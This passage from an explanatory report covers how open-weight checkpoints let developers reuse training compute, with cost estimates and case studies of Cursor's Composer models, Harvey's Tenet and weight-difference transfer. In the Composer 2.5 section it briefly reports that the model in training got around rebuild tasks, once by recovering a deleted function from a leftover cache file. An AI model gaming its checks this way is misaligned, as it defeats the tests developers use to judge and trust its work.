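# How openly released AI models let others reuse training compute, and what this means for the spread of capabilities

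## What is a released checkpoint, and what training compute does it hold?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and Moonshot AI's Kimi models. Training a model like these takes an enormous amount of computation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Someone who downloads the finished weights pays none of that, and can train the model further or use it to train other models. If this is a major way AI capabilities spread, rules that govern AI through the supply of computing power may reach less far than they seem to. Judging this requires knowing what the downloaded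 file contains and how much computation went into producing it.

### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum. The weights start out roughly random. In training, the network processes an example, and an algorithm measures how far the output is from the correct one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. Developers save many checkpoints during a run, partly so they can recover from crashes, but publish few of them.

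The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a typical large case. The model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge, and its weights were adjusted after every 67 million tokens, or about 230,000 times in all. The result of pretraining is called a base model. It has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with three more questions, because many pages of text list questions one after another.

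All later training is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains on examples of the behaviour its developer wants, such as requests paired with good answers. This works the same way as pretraining but uses far less data, chosen more carefully. The boundaries between stages are not fixed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a different family of models despite the name, describes a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and post-training. The smallest model in that family trained on about 5 trillion tokens in pretraining and another 0.6 trillion in mid-training, where it also learned to handle longer documents.

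Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of post-training that matters most for what follows, and it works differently. The model gets no answer to copy. It attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics the score can come from checking the final answer, for programming from running tests on the code. In the method that Moonshot used for Kimi K2, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training minimises the average, over those attempts, of

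(r − r̄ − τ · log(p_new / p_old))²

Here r is the score of one attempt, r̄ is the group's average score, p_old and p_new are the probabilities the model gives that attempt before and after the update, and τ is a constant. The square is smallest when log(p_new / p_old) equals (r − r̄)/τ. Attempts that score above the group's average therefore become more probable and those below it less probable, and a larger τ keeps these changes smaller. If every attempt gets the same score, r − r̄ is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from that problem, so Moonshot kept problems of moderate difficulty.

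RL takes a lot of compute because the model has to write its own training material. Pretraining text already exists, and a model can process thousands of its tokens in parallel. In RL, the model has to generate each attempt one token at a time, attempts can be very long, and the model needs fresh ones after an update. If the task is to fix a piece of software, each attempt also needs an isolated computer environment (a sandbox) to act in. Moonshot built a system that runs more than 10,000 sandboxes at once, and it had to find ways to keep chips busy while a sandbox responded, and to pause the slowest attempts and resume them in a later round. For this reason, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that RL gets less useful work out of each chip than pretraining does. RL updates are also slower. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*,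 Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how their company, Applied Compute, trained a coding agent from Kimi K2's successor, and they present 50 RL updates within a day as a good result.

### What developers release

Moonshot published two checkpoints of Kimi K2, the base model and the post-trained one, and its test results roughly show what post-training changed. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the base model scored 48 and the post-trained model 75. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the scores were 26 and 54. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, the score fell from 35 to 31. These gaps are approximate because the prompting differed (the base model saw worked examples first). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies for the view that models acquire most of their core knowledge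 in pretraining, and the Kimi K2 scores are consistent with it. Post-training seems mainly to teach a model to use that knowledge.

Not every developer releases both the base model and the post-trained one. According to *Kimi K2*, Alibaba released the post-trained version of Qwen3-235B but not the base model, so anyone who wants to do their own post-training must start from a model that already has Alibaba's. The Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 families include a checkpoint from every stage: base, after supervised fine-tuning, after training on preferences between answers, and after RL. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses these families because testing whether post-training makes models invent more citations requires comparing the same model before and after post-training. Commercial models behind an interface don't allow this comparison because the earlier version isn't available.

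People often call all of these models "open source". For ordinary software, the term means that the source code is available under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The equivalent for a model would include the training data and training code as well as the weights. On the scale set out by Bengio and colleagues, Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 come as weights only; BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, comes with data and code but with limits on use; and fully open models come with data and code and without such limits. Sources still use the terms loosely. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card calls K2's successor "open-weight", while Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* calls it "open-source". Licences also vary. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*, the licence for the reasoning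 version of K2 requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, or more than 100 million monthly users, to display the model's name in their commercial products.

The missing data and code limit how others can reuse a model's training. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains that an organisation with only the weights can keep using the model and train it further, but cannot rebuild it with a different data mix, pretraining objective or architecture. The downloader gets the result of one training run, including its design choices.

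### Counting the compute

The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers rarely publish a total, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, shows where the standard formula comes from. When a token passes forward through the network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs about 2 FLOP per weight. Working out how each weight should change means going back through the network, which costs twice as much again, about 4. Together that makes 6, and so

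training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

"Parameters" here means, near enough, weights. The word "active" matters for models like Kimi K2, which has a mixture-of-experts design. Most of its layers contain 384 alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only 8 of them, plus one that all tokens share. Of K2's 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion do any work on a given token. The estimate is then

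6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the total parameter count by mistake would make the answer about 32 times too large.

Denain and Wu assume that an Nvidia H800, the chip Moonshot used, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that peak, and that renting one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25 per cent of peak, a single H800 would need roughly 385 years to perform the three septillion operations in K2's pretraining. Across the assumed ranges, renting the chips would cost between about $3.6 million and $17 million.

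Much of the gap between that figure and "hundreds of millions" comes from spending the formula leaves out. When press reports put the training cost of Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version, at $4.6 million, Moonshot's chief executive Yang Zhilin replied that this was not an official number and that "a major part is research and experiments", as Lv (2025) reported in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*. According to Denain and Wu, the final training runs of released models took 9.6 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, and over roughly the following year 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These shares of spending have wide error bars, and the shares of actual operations may differ because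 experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. To make synthetic data for K2, Moonshot had a language model rewrite knowledge-heavy and mathematical texts in several versions, and generated more than 20,000 imaginary software tools for K2 to practise on.

The 3 × 10²⁴ figure also excludes RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10 FLOP per parameter for every token of an attempt: 2 for the forward pass that generates it, 2 for the forward pass that evaluates it with a reference model, and the usual 6 for learning from it. As an invented example, suppose a model with 32 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long. That takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A million such problems would take 5 × 10²² FLOP, a little under 2 per cent of K2's pretraining compute. RL's share of the cost would be higher than its share of the compute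 because of the idle chips, and a developer who used more problems or longer attempts could raise both shares considerably.

Published totals therefore need careful reading. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, uses the same formula and calls the result "an estimate, not a measured total". Its figure for its own model leaves out RL, and its figures for rival models cover different training stages depending on the model.

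Inherited compute is the training compute that the original developer used to produce a checkpoint. Added compute is what someone else uses to train it further. Epoch AI's database similarly lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Lawmakers who attach duties to a compute threshold must also choose which of the two to count.

### Why copying costs so little

A checkpoint "holds" training compute only in the sense that someone would need about that much compute to produce equally good weights again. The weights are stored in an ordinary file. At two bytes each, K2's 1.04 trillion weights take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. After every round of training, Moonshot's RL system sends the complete set of weights to all the machines in its training cluster in under 30 seconds.

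The published file is much smaller than the checkpoint a developer uses during training. Feng and Bertoncini estimate a full training checkpoint of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, at about 28 terabytes, or ten bytes per parameter. Besides the working weights, the training software keeps a more precise master copy and two running averages of past adjustments. Moonshot released K3 with most of its weights rounded to four bits, which makes the download about a twentieth the size of the full checkpoint. Anyone who trains the released model further restarts the running averages from zero.

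Copying a checkpoint doesn't use it up. A million people can each hold a complete copy, whereas a chip can't do a second training run while it is busy with the first. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Release is also permanent. A hosting site can stop casual users by taking a file down, but nobody can recall the copies people have already made. Running a model, however, requires computing hardware for every use. K3, for example, needs two servers of Nvidia's B300 chips to run well.

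### The argument from reuse

These facts about cost and copying support a four-step argument about how AI capabilities spread and what governments can do about it.

1. Much of the cost of a capability is training compute, and the weights store the result. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion.
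2. Others can reuse released weights in several ways. They can continue the training. They can work out how RL changed one model's weights and add that change to another model. Or they can train a second model to imitate the first one's outputs, which is called distillation.
3. A downstream developer, meaning a person or organisation that builds a model from someone else's checkpoint, therefore pays only for what it adds. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for instance, built on a Kimi model and did not have to pay for Moonshot's pretraining again.
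4. Control of large-scale compute, whether through limits on chip sales or through duties on very large training runs, therefore affects who gets a capability first more than who gets it later. Once a developer has the capability, the decisive step is the decision to release the weights.

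## What does a developer save by continuing to train someone else's model?

A downstream developer supplies only the compute for the training it adds, which can be a tiny or very large amount. A firm that wants a model to write in its house style might add a few hundred dollars' worth of compute to a model that cost millions to train. The maker of Cursor added several times the compute that went into the Kimi model it started from. (Cursor has been called Grok Build since late November 2026; see Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) Both developers skip the pretraining of the donor, the released model whose training they reuse. That pretraining accounts for nearly all of the compute in the firm's finished model, but only a minority of the compute in Cursor's.

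### Ways to continue the training

Fine-tuning on examples is usually the cheapest. Suppose a developer has 100,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, on a model with Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters. At six operations per active parameter per token, this takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or about 0.004 per cent of K2's pretraining. With the chip speeds and rents that Denain and Wu assume, it comes to roughly 130 hours of H800 time, for $200 to $400.

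Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training, using text the new developer chooses, such as code or court judgments. It can add knowledge that the original model lacks, and the compute it needs grows with the amount of text. Training K2 on a trillion more tokens would add about 6 per cent to its pretraining compute. The developer can then use RL for as long as it has tasks that are hard enough.

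If all the weights can change, the full training checkpoint, about 28 terabytes for Kimi K3, has to fit in the memory of the training chips. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. The weights of a layer form a matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the layer then computes with

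W + BA

in place of W. The number r is the rank of the add-on. If W is 4,000 by 4,000 and r is 64, W holds 16 million weights, while B and A together hold 512,000, about 3 per cent as many. Only these need the precise master copies and running averages that a training checkpoint contains. B starts at zero, so training begins from the donor's exact behaviour.

LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory. The backward pass takes four operations per weight, two to carry the error back through the layers and two to work out how each weight should change. LoRA still needs the first two and avoids most of the second two. In RL, generating the model's attempts also takes as much compute as usual. BA can express only a limited range of changes to W, so a developer planning a large amount of training may prefer to update all the weights, as Cursor did.

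### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for programming agents, on 19 March 2026. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its training. Cursor's research team compared three open-weight models as possible starting points: DeepSeek V3.2, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which is Moonshot's extended version of K2 and has the same number of parameters.

Cursor chose K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems, although it did best on only one of three tests. That test asked factual questions about code, taken from cases where an earlier Composer had needed to look something up. K2.5 answered 83.2 per cent correctly, GLM-5 79.2 and DeepSeek 68.9. DeepSeek did best on the other two, which were reconstructing a file after a long series of edits and predicting the text of Cursor's private codebase, which none of the models could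 have seen in training. Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, wrote on X that K2.5 had proved the strongest on tests of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, but the codebase test measured perplexity and DeepSeek did best on it. The close results suggest that Cursor could have managed with another base model.

The team judged the candidate models on their knowledge and memory, and expected to add the other abilities itself. It deliberately ignored tests of how well each candidate worked as a coding agent, because RL changes that ability so much.

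Cursor then continued pretraining the model in three phases, on data that was mostly code. The first phase used most of the compute and trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter second phase extended this to 256,000 tokens so that the model could work with long files and histories. The last phase briefly fine-tuned the model on selected coding tasks. Cursor also added layers that predict several tokens ahead, which makes the finished model run faster.

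Cursor tested whether continued pretraining still matters when a great deal of RL follows, using a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. It gave three copies small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same short fine-tuning and RL run. The copies that predicted code better before RL earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps. Three copies of one model are thin evidence for a general rule, but the result fits the idea that RL achieves more on a better base model. If so, a developer who starts from a better donor model also gets more out of its own RL.

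The RL resembles the method described for Kimi K2. Cursor updated all the weights and never trained on the same task twice. It rewarded correct code, good style and clear communication, and it penalised long attempts, most heavily on easy tasks.

Cursor ran RL asynchronously, with some machines generating attempts continuously while others updated the weights, so that chips did not sit idle while the slowest attempts finished. With this method, an attempt can come from weights several updates old, so the model learns from behaviour it no longer has. To limit this, Cursor sent new weights to the generating machines even in the middle of an attempt. It sent only the changes since the last update, which compress to a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model because RL alters the weights so little at each step. Fireworks AI, a cloud company that ran the generating machines, could therefore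 use clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct link to the training cluster.

Cursor saw its model's average score and best-of-K score both rise during RL. Best-of-K counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts succeeds, and Cursor concluded that the model had learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Some researchers argue that RL mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, in which case the average should rise but best-of-K should not. Cursor's result is some evidence that heavy RL gives a donor model new abilities as well as making it more reliable, although a larger K might have found more of those solutions before RL began.

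The table gives Cursor's scores for K2.5, Composer 2 and the next version, Composer 2.5, with Moonshot's own figures for K2.5 in brackets. CursorBench is Cursor's private test, and scores from versions 3 and 3.1 are not comparable.

| Model | CursorBench-3 | CursorBench 3.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | – | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
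| Composer 2.5 | – | 63.2 | 79.8 | 69.3 |

The 25-point gain on CursorBench-3 put Composer 2 between two leading closed models of the time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (58.2) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9). But Cursor built that test from its own engineers' sessions and trained Composer in the same harness the test uses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The public tests show smaller gains. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real software problems in several programming languages, Composer 2 beat K2.5 by 8.6 points in Cursor's harness but by only 0.7 points using Moonshot's figure for K2.5. Among the public tests, Terminal-Bench shows the clearest improvement, at 11 to 14 points.

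### The inherited share

A simple ratio describes how much of a finished model's training compute came from the donor:

inherited share = inherited compute ÷ (inherited compute + added compute)

If a share s of a model's total training compute came from the donor, the downstream developer added (1 − s)/s times the donor's compute. Without the release, the developer would have needed 1/(1 − s) times as much compute as it used.

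In 2025 the best-known example of cheap reinforcement learning was R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from its own V3 base. DeepSeek put the cost of V3 at $5.6 million and reported in *Nature* that September that the further training to produce R1 cost $294,000. V3 therefore accounted for about 95 per cent of the combined cost. Anyone who downloaded V3 and knew how to do the further training could in principle have done it for the remaining 5 per cent.

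Cursor's models show that the share of compute a developer saves can shrink as it does more training of its own. For Composer 1.5, released in early 2026, Cursor used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model. This post-training took more compute than the base model's pretraining, according to Digital Applied, a marketing agency's blog relaying Cursor's account. For Composer 2, about a quarter of the compute came from the base model, Moonshot's Kimi, as Cursor's Lee Robinson said in a statement covered in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor's product page *Composer* attributes 85 per cent of the compute to Cursor's own training, which leaves 15 per cent for Moonshot's.

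| Model | Inherited share | Added compute, as a multiple of inherited | Compute needed without the release, as a multiple of added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented fine-tune above | 99.996% | 0.00004 | about 26,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 (by cost) | 95% | 0.05 | 20 |
| Composer 1.5 | under 50% | over 1 | under 2 |
| Composer 2 | about 25% | 3 | 1.33 |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 5.7 | 1.18 |

Reusing an open model saves a developer nearly all of the training compute if it only fine-tunes the model lightly. Every developer that starts from K2.5 saves the same absolute amount, but the saving was a smaller share for Cursor's Composer 2.5 because Cursor added 5.7 times the compute used to train K2.5. Pretraining an equivalent of K2.5 would have raised the compute of Cursor's final training by only about 18 per cent. Cursor could probably have done that pretraining itself, and it has since begun training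 a larger model from scratch.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the company put more compute into the model but started from the same K2.5 checkpoint as before. It trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had previously. The extra tasks were needed because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems, which left little for it to learn through RL. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model in training has to rebuild it, and the program's tests check the result. Composer sometimes found ways around the work, in one case by recovering a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file.

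BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart on Cursor's page that splits Moonshot's 15 per cent equally between K2 and the further training that turned K2 into K2.5. If K2's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP make up 7.5 per cent of the total, the total for Composer 2.5 is about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Cursor's part is about 3.4 × 10²⁵. The same reasoning gives roughly 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Cursor's part of Composer 2. These estimates assume that Cursor counted Moonshot's compute in the standard way, which is uncertain.

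These shares are rough estimates, and they come from Cursor, which has the most to gain from a low inherited share. Robinson gave his figure of a quarter after users discovered that Cursor had launched Composer 2 without naming its base. Sanger described Cursor's contribution in a post as "a 4x scale-up", which could mean that either the total or the addition was four times the base. Synopticon Research calculates both readings from a base cost of $8.8 million. The first gives an addition of $26 million and an inherited share of 25 per cent, which matches Robinson's figure, and the second gives $35 million and 20 per cent.

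The way one counts RL matters more. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts ten operations per parameter for each token of an attempt, but only six of them go on learning from it. If everything Cursor added to Composer 2 was RL counted at ten operations, counting only those six would reduce the addition to 1.8 times the base and raise the inherited share to 36 per cent. Counting money instead of operations lowers the inherited share. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve only 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed in RL, so an operation costs about twice as much there as in pretraining. If the addition was all RL, Moonshot's part of Composer 2's cost would then be nearer 14 per cent, although Cursor's use of newer chips and less precise arithmetic would have offset some of this. Cursor has not said how its addition divides between continued pretraining and RL, so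 75 and 85 per cent are upper limits for RL's share. These choices also have some legal weight, because EU law compares added with inherited compute.

### What the share leaves out

The share covers only the training that went into the final weights, not Moonshot's experiments, failed runs and synthetic data. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final runs took roughly 10 to 23 per cent of research compute. If the same fraction applied at Moonshot, the $8.8 million estimate for K2.5 would imply a total research compute cost of between $39 million and $92 million.

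Cursor would not have had to repeat all of that. Moonshot published much of its method, and a company that knows what works can skip many experiments that would fail. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their data, reasoning that companies behind the frontier should spend a larger fraction of their compute on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's fraction was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Cursor also runs its own experiments. If its ratio of experiments to final runs is like Moonshot's, counting both companies' research does not change the inherited share but multiplies the absolute saving by between four and ten.

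Besides saving compute, Cursor didn't have to collect and filter 15.5 trillion tokens or find an architecture and settings that stayed stable over a long run, because Moonshot had already done both. The time saved may matter more than avoiding either task. Pretraining has to finish before large-scale RL can begin, but a company that starts from someone else's weights goes straight to RL. K2.5 and Composer 2 both came out in the first quarter of 2026.

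The inherited 15 per cent of Composer 2.5's training compute also contributed more than its share suggests, because it made the other 85 per cent useful. A network with random weights would fail every coding task, and because all its attempts would score the same, it would learn nothing from RL, however much compute Cursor used.

However, a developer who builds heavily on one donor becomes dependent on it. Synopticon Research points out that Cursor could switch to another base, but would have to run its RL again at a cost of $26 million to $35 million, with no guarantee that the recipe would work. Access to K2.5 may not have been free either, since Moonshot said in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI under a commercial partnership.

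### Harvey's Tenet: a smaller addition

On 20 August 2026, Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for law firms, introduced Tenet, a research model that it and Fireworks AI post-trained from Kimi K3. They used reinforcement learning with rank-64 LoRA adapters on every part of the network, including all the experts. The model trained on about 1,750 invented legal matters. Each contained a short request written as if by a law firm partner, a set of documents, and a list of criteria for the finished work, about 50 on average. The model searched the documents and wrote a memo or contract, which another open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, graded. The reward combined the fraction of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, plus a bonus for a perfect score.

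The additional training for Tenet used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, or about 216,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, that would cost a little over $1 million. At 5 to 20 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would have performed about 0.9 to 3.5 × 10²³ operations. Even if K3, which has nearly three times as many parameters as K2, took no more compute to train, it would account for around 90 per cent or more of Tenet's total training compute. That share is much closer to R1's than to Composer's.

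On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet passed 19.7 per cent of the held-out tasks, against 10.8 per cent for K3, at nearly the same cost per task. On a separate set of contract tasks, the score rose from 9.3 to 11.3 per cent. Scores on tests of legal knowledge barely changed, as one would expect if RL mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows.

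These gains would be valuable to a law firm if they hold up, but the test sets are small. The main held-out set has 120 tasks, so Tenet passed about 24 and K3 about 13, and chance could easily shift either score by three points. The contracts set has 50 tasks, so each task is worth two points. The two main scores also came from different testers. Harvey tested Tenet in its own public harness, with an added tool for the model to declare that it has finished, and took K3's score from the testing company Vals AI.

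Other testers have reported quite different scores for K3 on the same benchmark. Vals AI re-ran the benchmark in November with corrected tasks and an improved harness, and its *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives K3 12.9 per cent. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* gives it 14.9 per cent. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product site, cites 26.7 per cent from a run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. This last score is higher than Tenet's, but it doesn't mean that Harvey's training made K3 worse.

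*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes several changes that Artificial Analysis made at once. Artificial Analysis used its own harness, which shortens the record of earlier work when the model's context window fills up. It replaced Harvey's tools for producing documents with a simple way to run code. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only grader, whereas Vals AI averages the verdicts of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Artificial Analysis has since replaced this version with one that has three judges and gives no credit for work containing a serious fabrication, and its old and new scores are not comparable either.

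The all-or-nothing rule magnifies such differences. Suppose a task has 50 criteria and a model has a 97 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will pass the whole task 0.97⁵⁰, or 22 per cent, of the time. At 96 per cent per criterion, that falls to 13 per cent. A slightly stricter judge can therefore cut a model's score by about 40 per cent for the same work.

The harness can matter as much as the training. In *CS224R Final Writeup*, a student project at Stanford, a small Qwen model met 40 per cent of the criteria in its original harness and 69 per cent in a specialised legal one, with no change to its weights. The students then tried to train the same skill into the model for use in Harvey's ordinary harness, but most of their methods failed. The harness also made a large difference in Harvey's own results. On Mercor's test of corporate legal work, Tenet scored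 74.0 per cent against a published 58.8 for K3. But the unmodified K3 reached 67.5 when Harvey ran it in the harness used for Tenet, so the harness accounts for nearly 9 points of the 15-point gain and the training for the other 6.5.

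## Can reinforcement learning done on one model be added to another by arithmetic?

Continuing a donor's training saves the cost of pretraining, but Cursor and Harvey still had to pay for their own reinforcement learning (RL). Weight arithmetic could remove much of that cost too. If a developer publishes a model's weights from both before and after RL, anyone can subtract the earlier weights from the later ones to find how RL changed each weight. Adding these changes to another model, the recipient, sometimes gives that model the donor's new abilities without any training.

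### The calculation

Let θ_before and θ_after be the donor's weights before and after a stage of training. The weight difference is

v = θ_after − θ_before

and the new model is

θ_new = θ_recipient + λv

where λ sets the strength. Suppose RL moved one of the donor's weights from 0.5120 to 0.5123, and the weight in the same position in the recipient is 0.4980. The difference is 0.0003, so the recipient's weight becomes 0.4983 at full strength (λ = 1) or 0.49815 at half strength. The same calculation applies to every other weight. Papers also call v a task vector, diff vector or reasoning vector.

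For a model with 8 billion weights, one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition per weight come to 2.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. The model does about that much arithmetic to read one and a half tokens. An RL run is vastly larger. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran RL for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem, or about 1.6 million attempts. They allowed up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. If the average were 4,000, the same run on an 8-billion-parameter model would take, at ten operations per weight per token,

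10 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.64 × 10⁶ × 4,000) ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 20 billion times as much as the weight arithmetic.

Adding one network's weight changes to another can be expected to work only if their units are arranged in roughly the same way. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, moves the weights to different positions without changing the network's outputs. Networks trained from different random weights end up with their units arranged differently, so a change that improves one is close to noise in the other. Models that descend from the same checkpoint mostly keep the same arrangement, because later training moves each weight only a little. Most experiments with weight differences therefore stay within one family of models.

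### From one version of Llama to another

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, used Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 and 3.1. Meta released each as a base model and as a post-trained model called Instruct. Lin and colleagues subtracted the 3.0 base from 3.0 Instruct and added the difference, without scaling it, to the 3.1 base. They also did the reverse, adding the 3.1 difference to the 3.0 base. The table shows scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

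| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| 3.0 base + 3.1 difference | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| 3.1 base + 3.0 difference | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |

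Both base models became good at following instructions without any further training. On LiveCodeBench, the programming test, the 3.1 base gained 15.7 points from the 3.0 difference, according to the published version of the paper. MATH scores depended much more on the post-training than on the base. The 3.0 base scored 44.7 with 3.1's post-training, far above Meta's own 3.0 Instruct, while the 3.1 base scored only 29.9 with 3.0's post-training. The benefit of Meta's better mathematical training therefore transferred to the older model.

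Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, ran the same experiment at Meta and got similar results for the 8-billion-parameter model. At 70 billion parameters, the 3.1 base with the 3.0 difference added reached about 95 per cent of 3.1 Instruct's performance on average. It nearly matched 3.1 Instruct on a test of calling software tools (77.7 against 77.9), but again scored much lower on MATH (49.8 against 66.2).

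Few people would need this particular model, despite the post-training "at Zero Cost" advertised in the paper's subtitle, because Llama 3.1 Instruct is also free to download and does better on most of the tests. The arithmetic is more useful when nobody has released an equivalent model, and both groups tried such cases.

Cao and colleagues took a medical model that a third party had fine-tuned from Llama 3 and added the difference between its weights and Llama 3's to Llama 3.1. The original medical model averaged 93.0 per cent on six medical tests, the new one 89.8 and the ordinary Llama 3 Instruct 77.5. The new model kept most of the effect of the specialist training and was also better at following instructions. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 15,000 examples each of Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added the weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. The latter's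 score on a translated knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2 in Turkish and from 27.6 to 32.3 in Malagasy. In Sinhala it fell from 33.0 to 32.3, because Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

Developers can also add a weight difference to a model after continued pretraining. Cao and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 base model on a document it had never seen, then added the weight difference from Meta's post-training of 3.1. The 8-billion-parameter version correctly answered 77 per cent of 60 questions about the document, while the original Instruct model answered none. It followed instructions as well as the original, but its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 69.5 to 60.4, and its tool-calling score fell from 67.9 to 56.5. The 70-billion-parameter version lost much less. A developer of programming agents like Cursor would care about those skills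 and would probably need to do some post-training of its own to recover them.

### Isolating the reinforcement learning

The Llama differences cover all of post-training, so they don't show how well the RL stage transfers by itself. The Tülu 3 models, which were trained from the Llama 3.1 base and have a public checkpoint for every stage, allow a rough test. Lin and colleagues subtracted that base from each Tülu checkpoint and added the results to the Llama 3.0 base. The recipient scored 81.1 on GSM8K with the stages through preference training, and 85.1 with the RL stage as well. In Tülu itself, RL had raised the score by 3.8 points, so the recipient's gain of 4.0 suggests that nearly all of the improvement carried over. But RL barely changed either model's scores on the other tests, and most of the recipient's gains came from the earlier stages.

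Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate the effect of RL by comparing two public versions of Qwen2.5, one fine-tuned on the GSM8K training problems and the other trained on the same problems with RL. They subtracted the fine-tuned weights from the RL-trained weights, hoping to cancel whatever both models had learned from the data, and added the difference to the official Qwen2.5 Instruct model.

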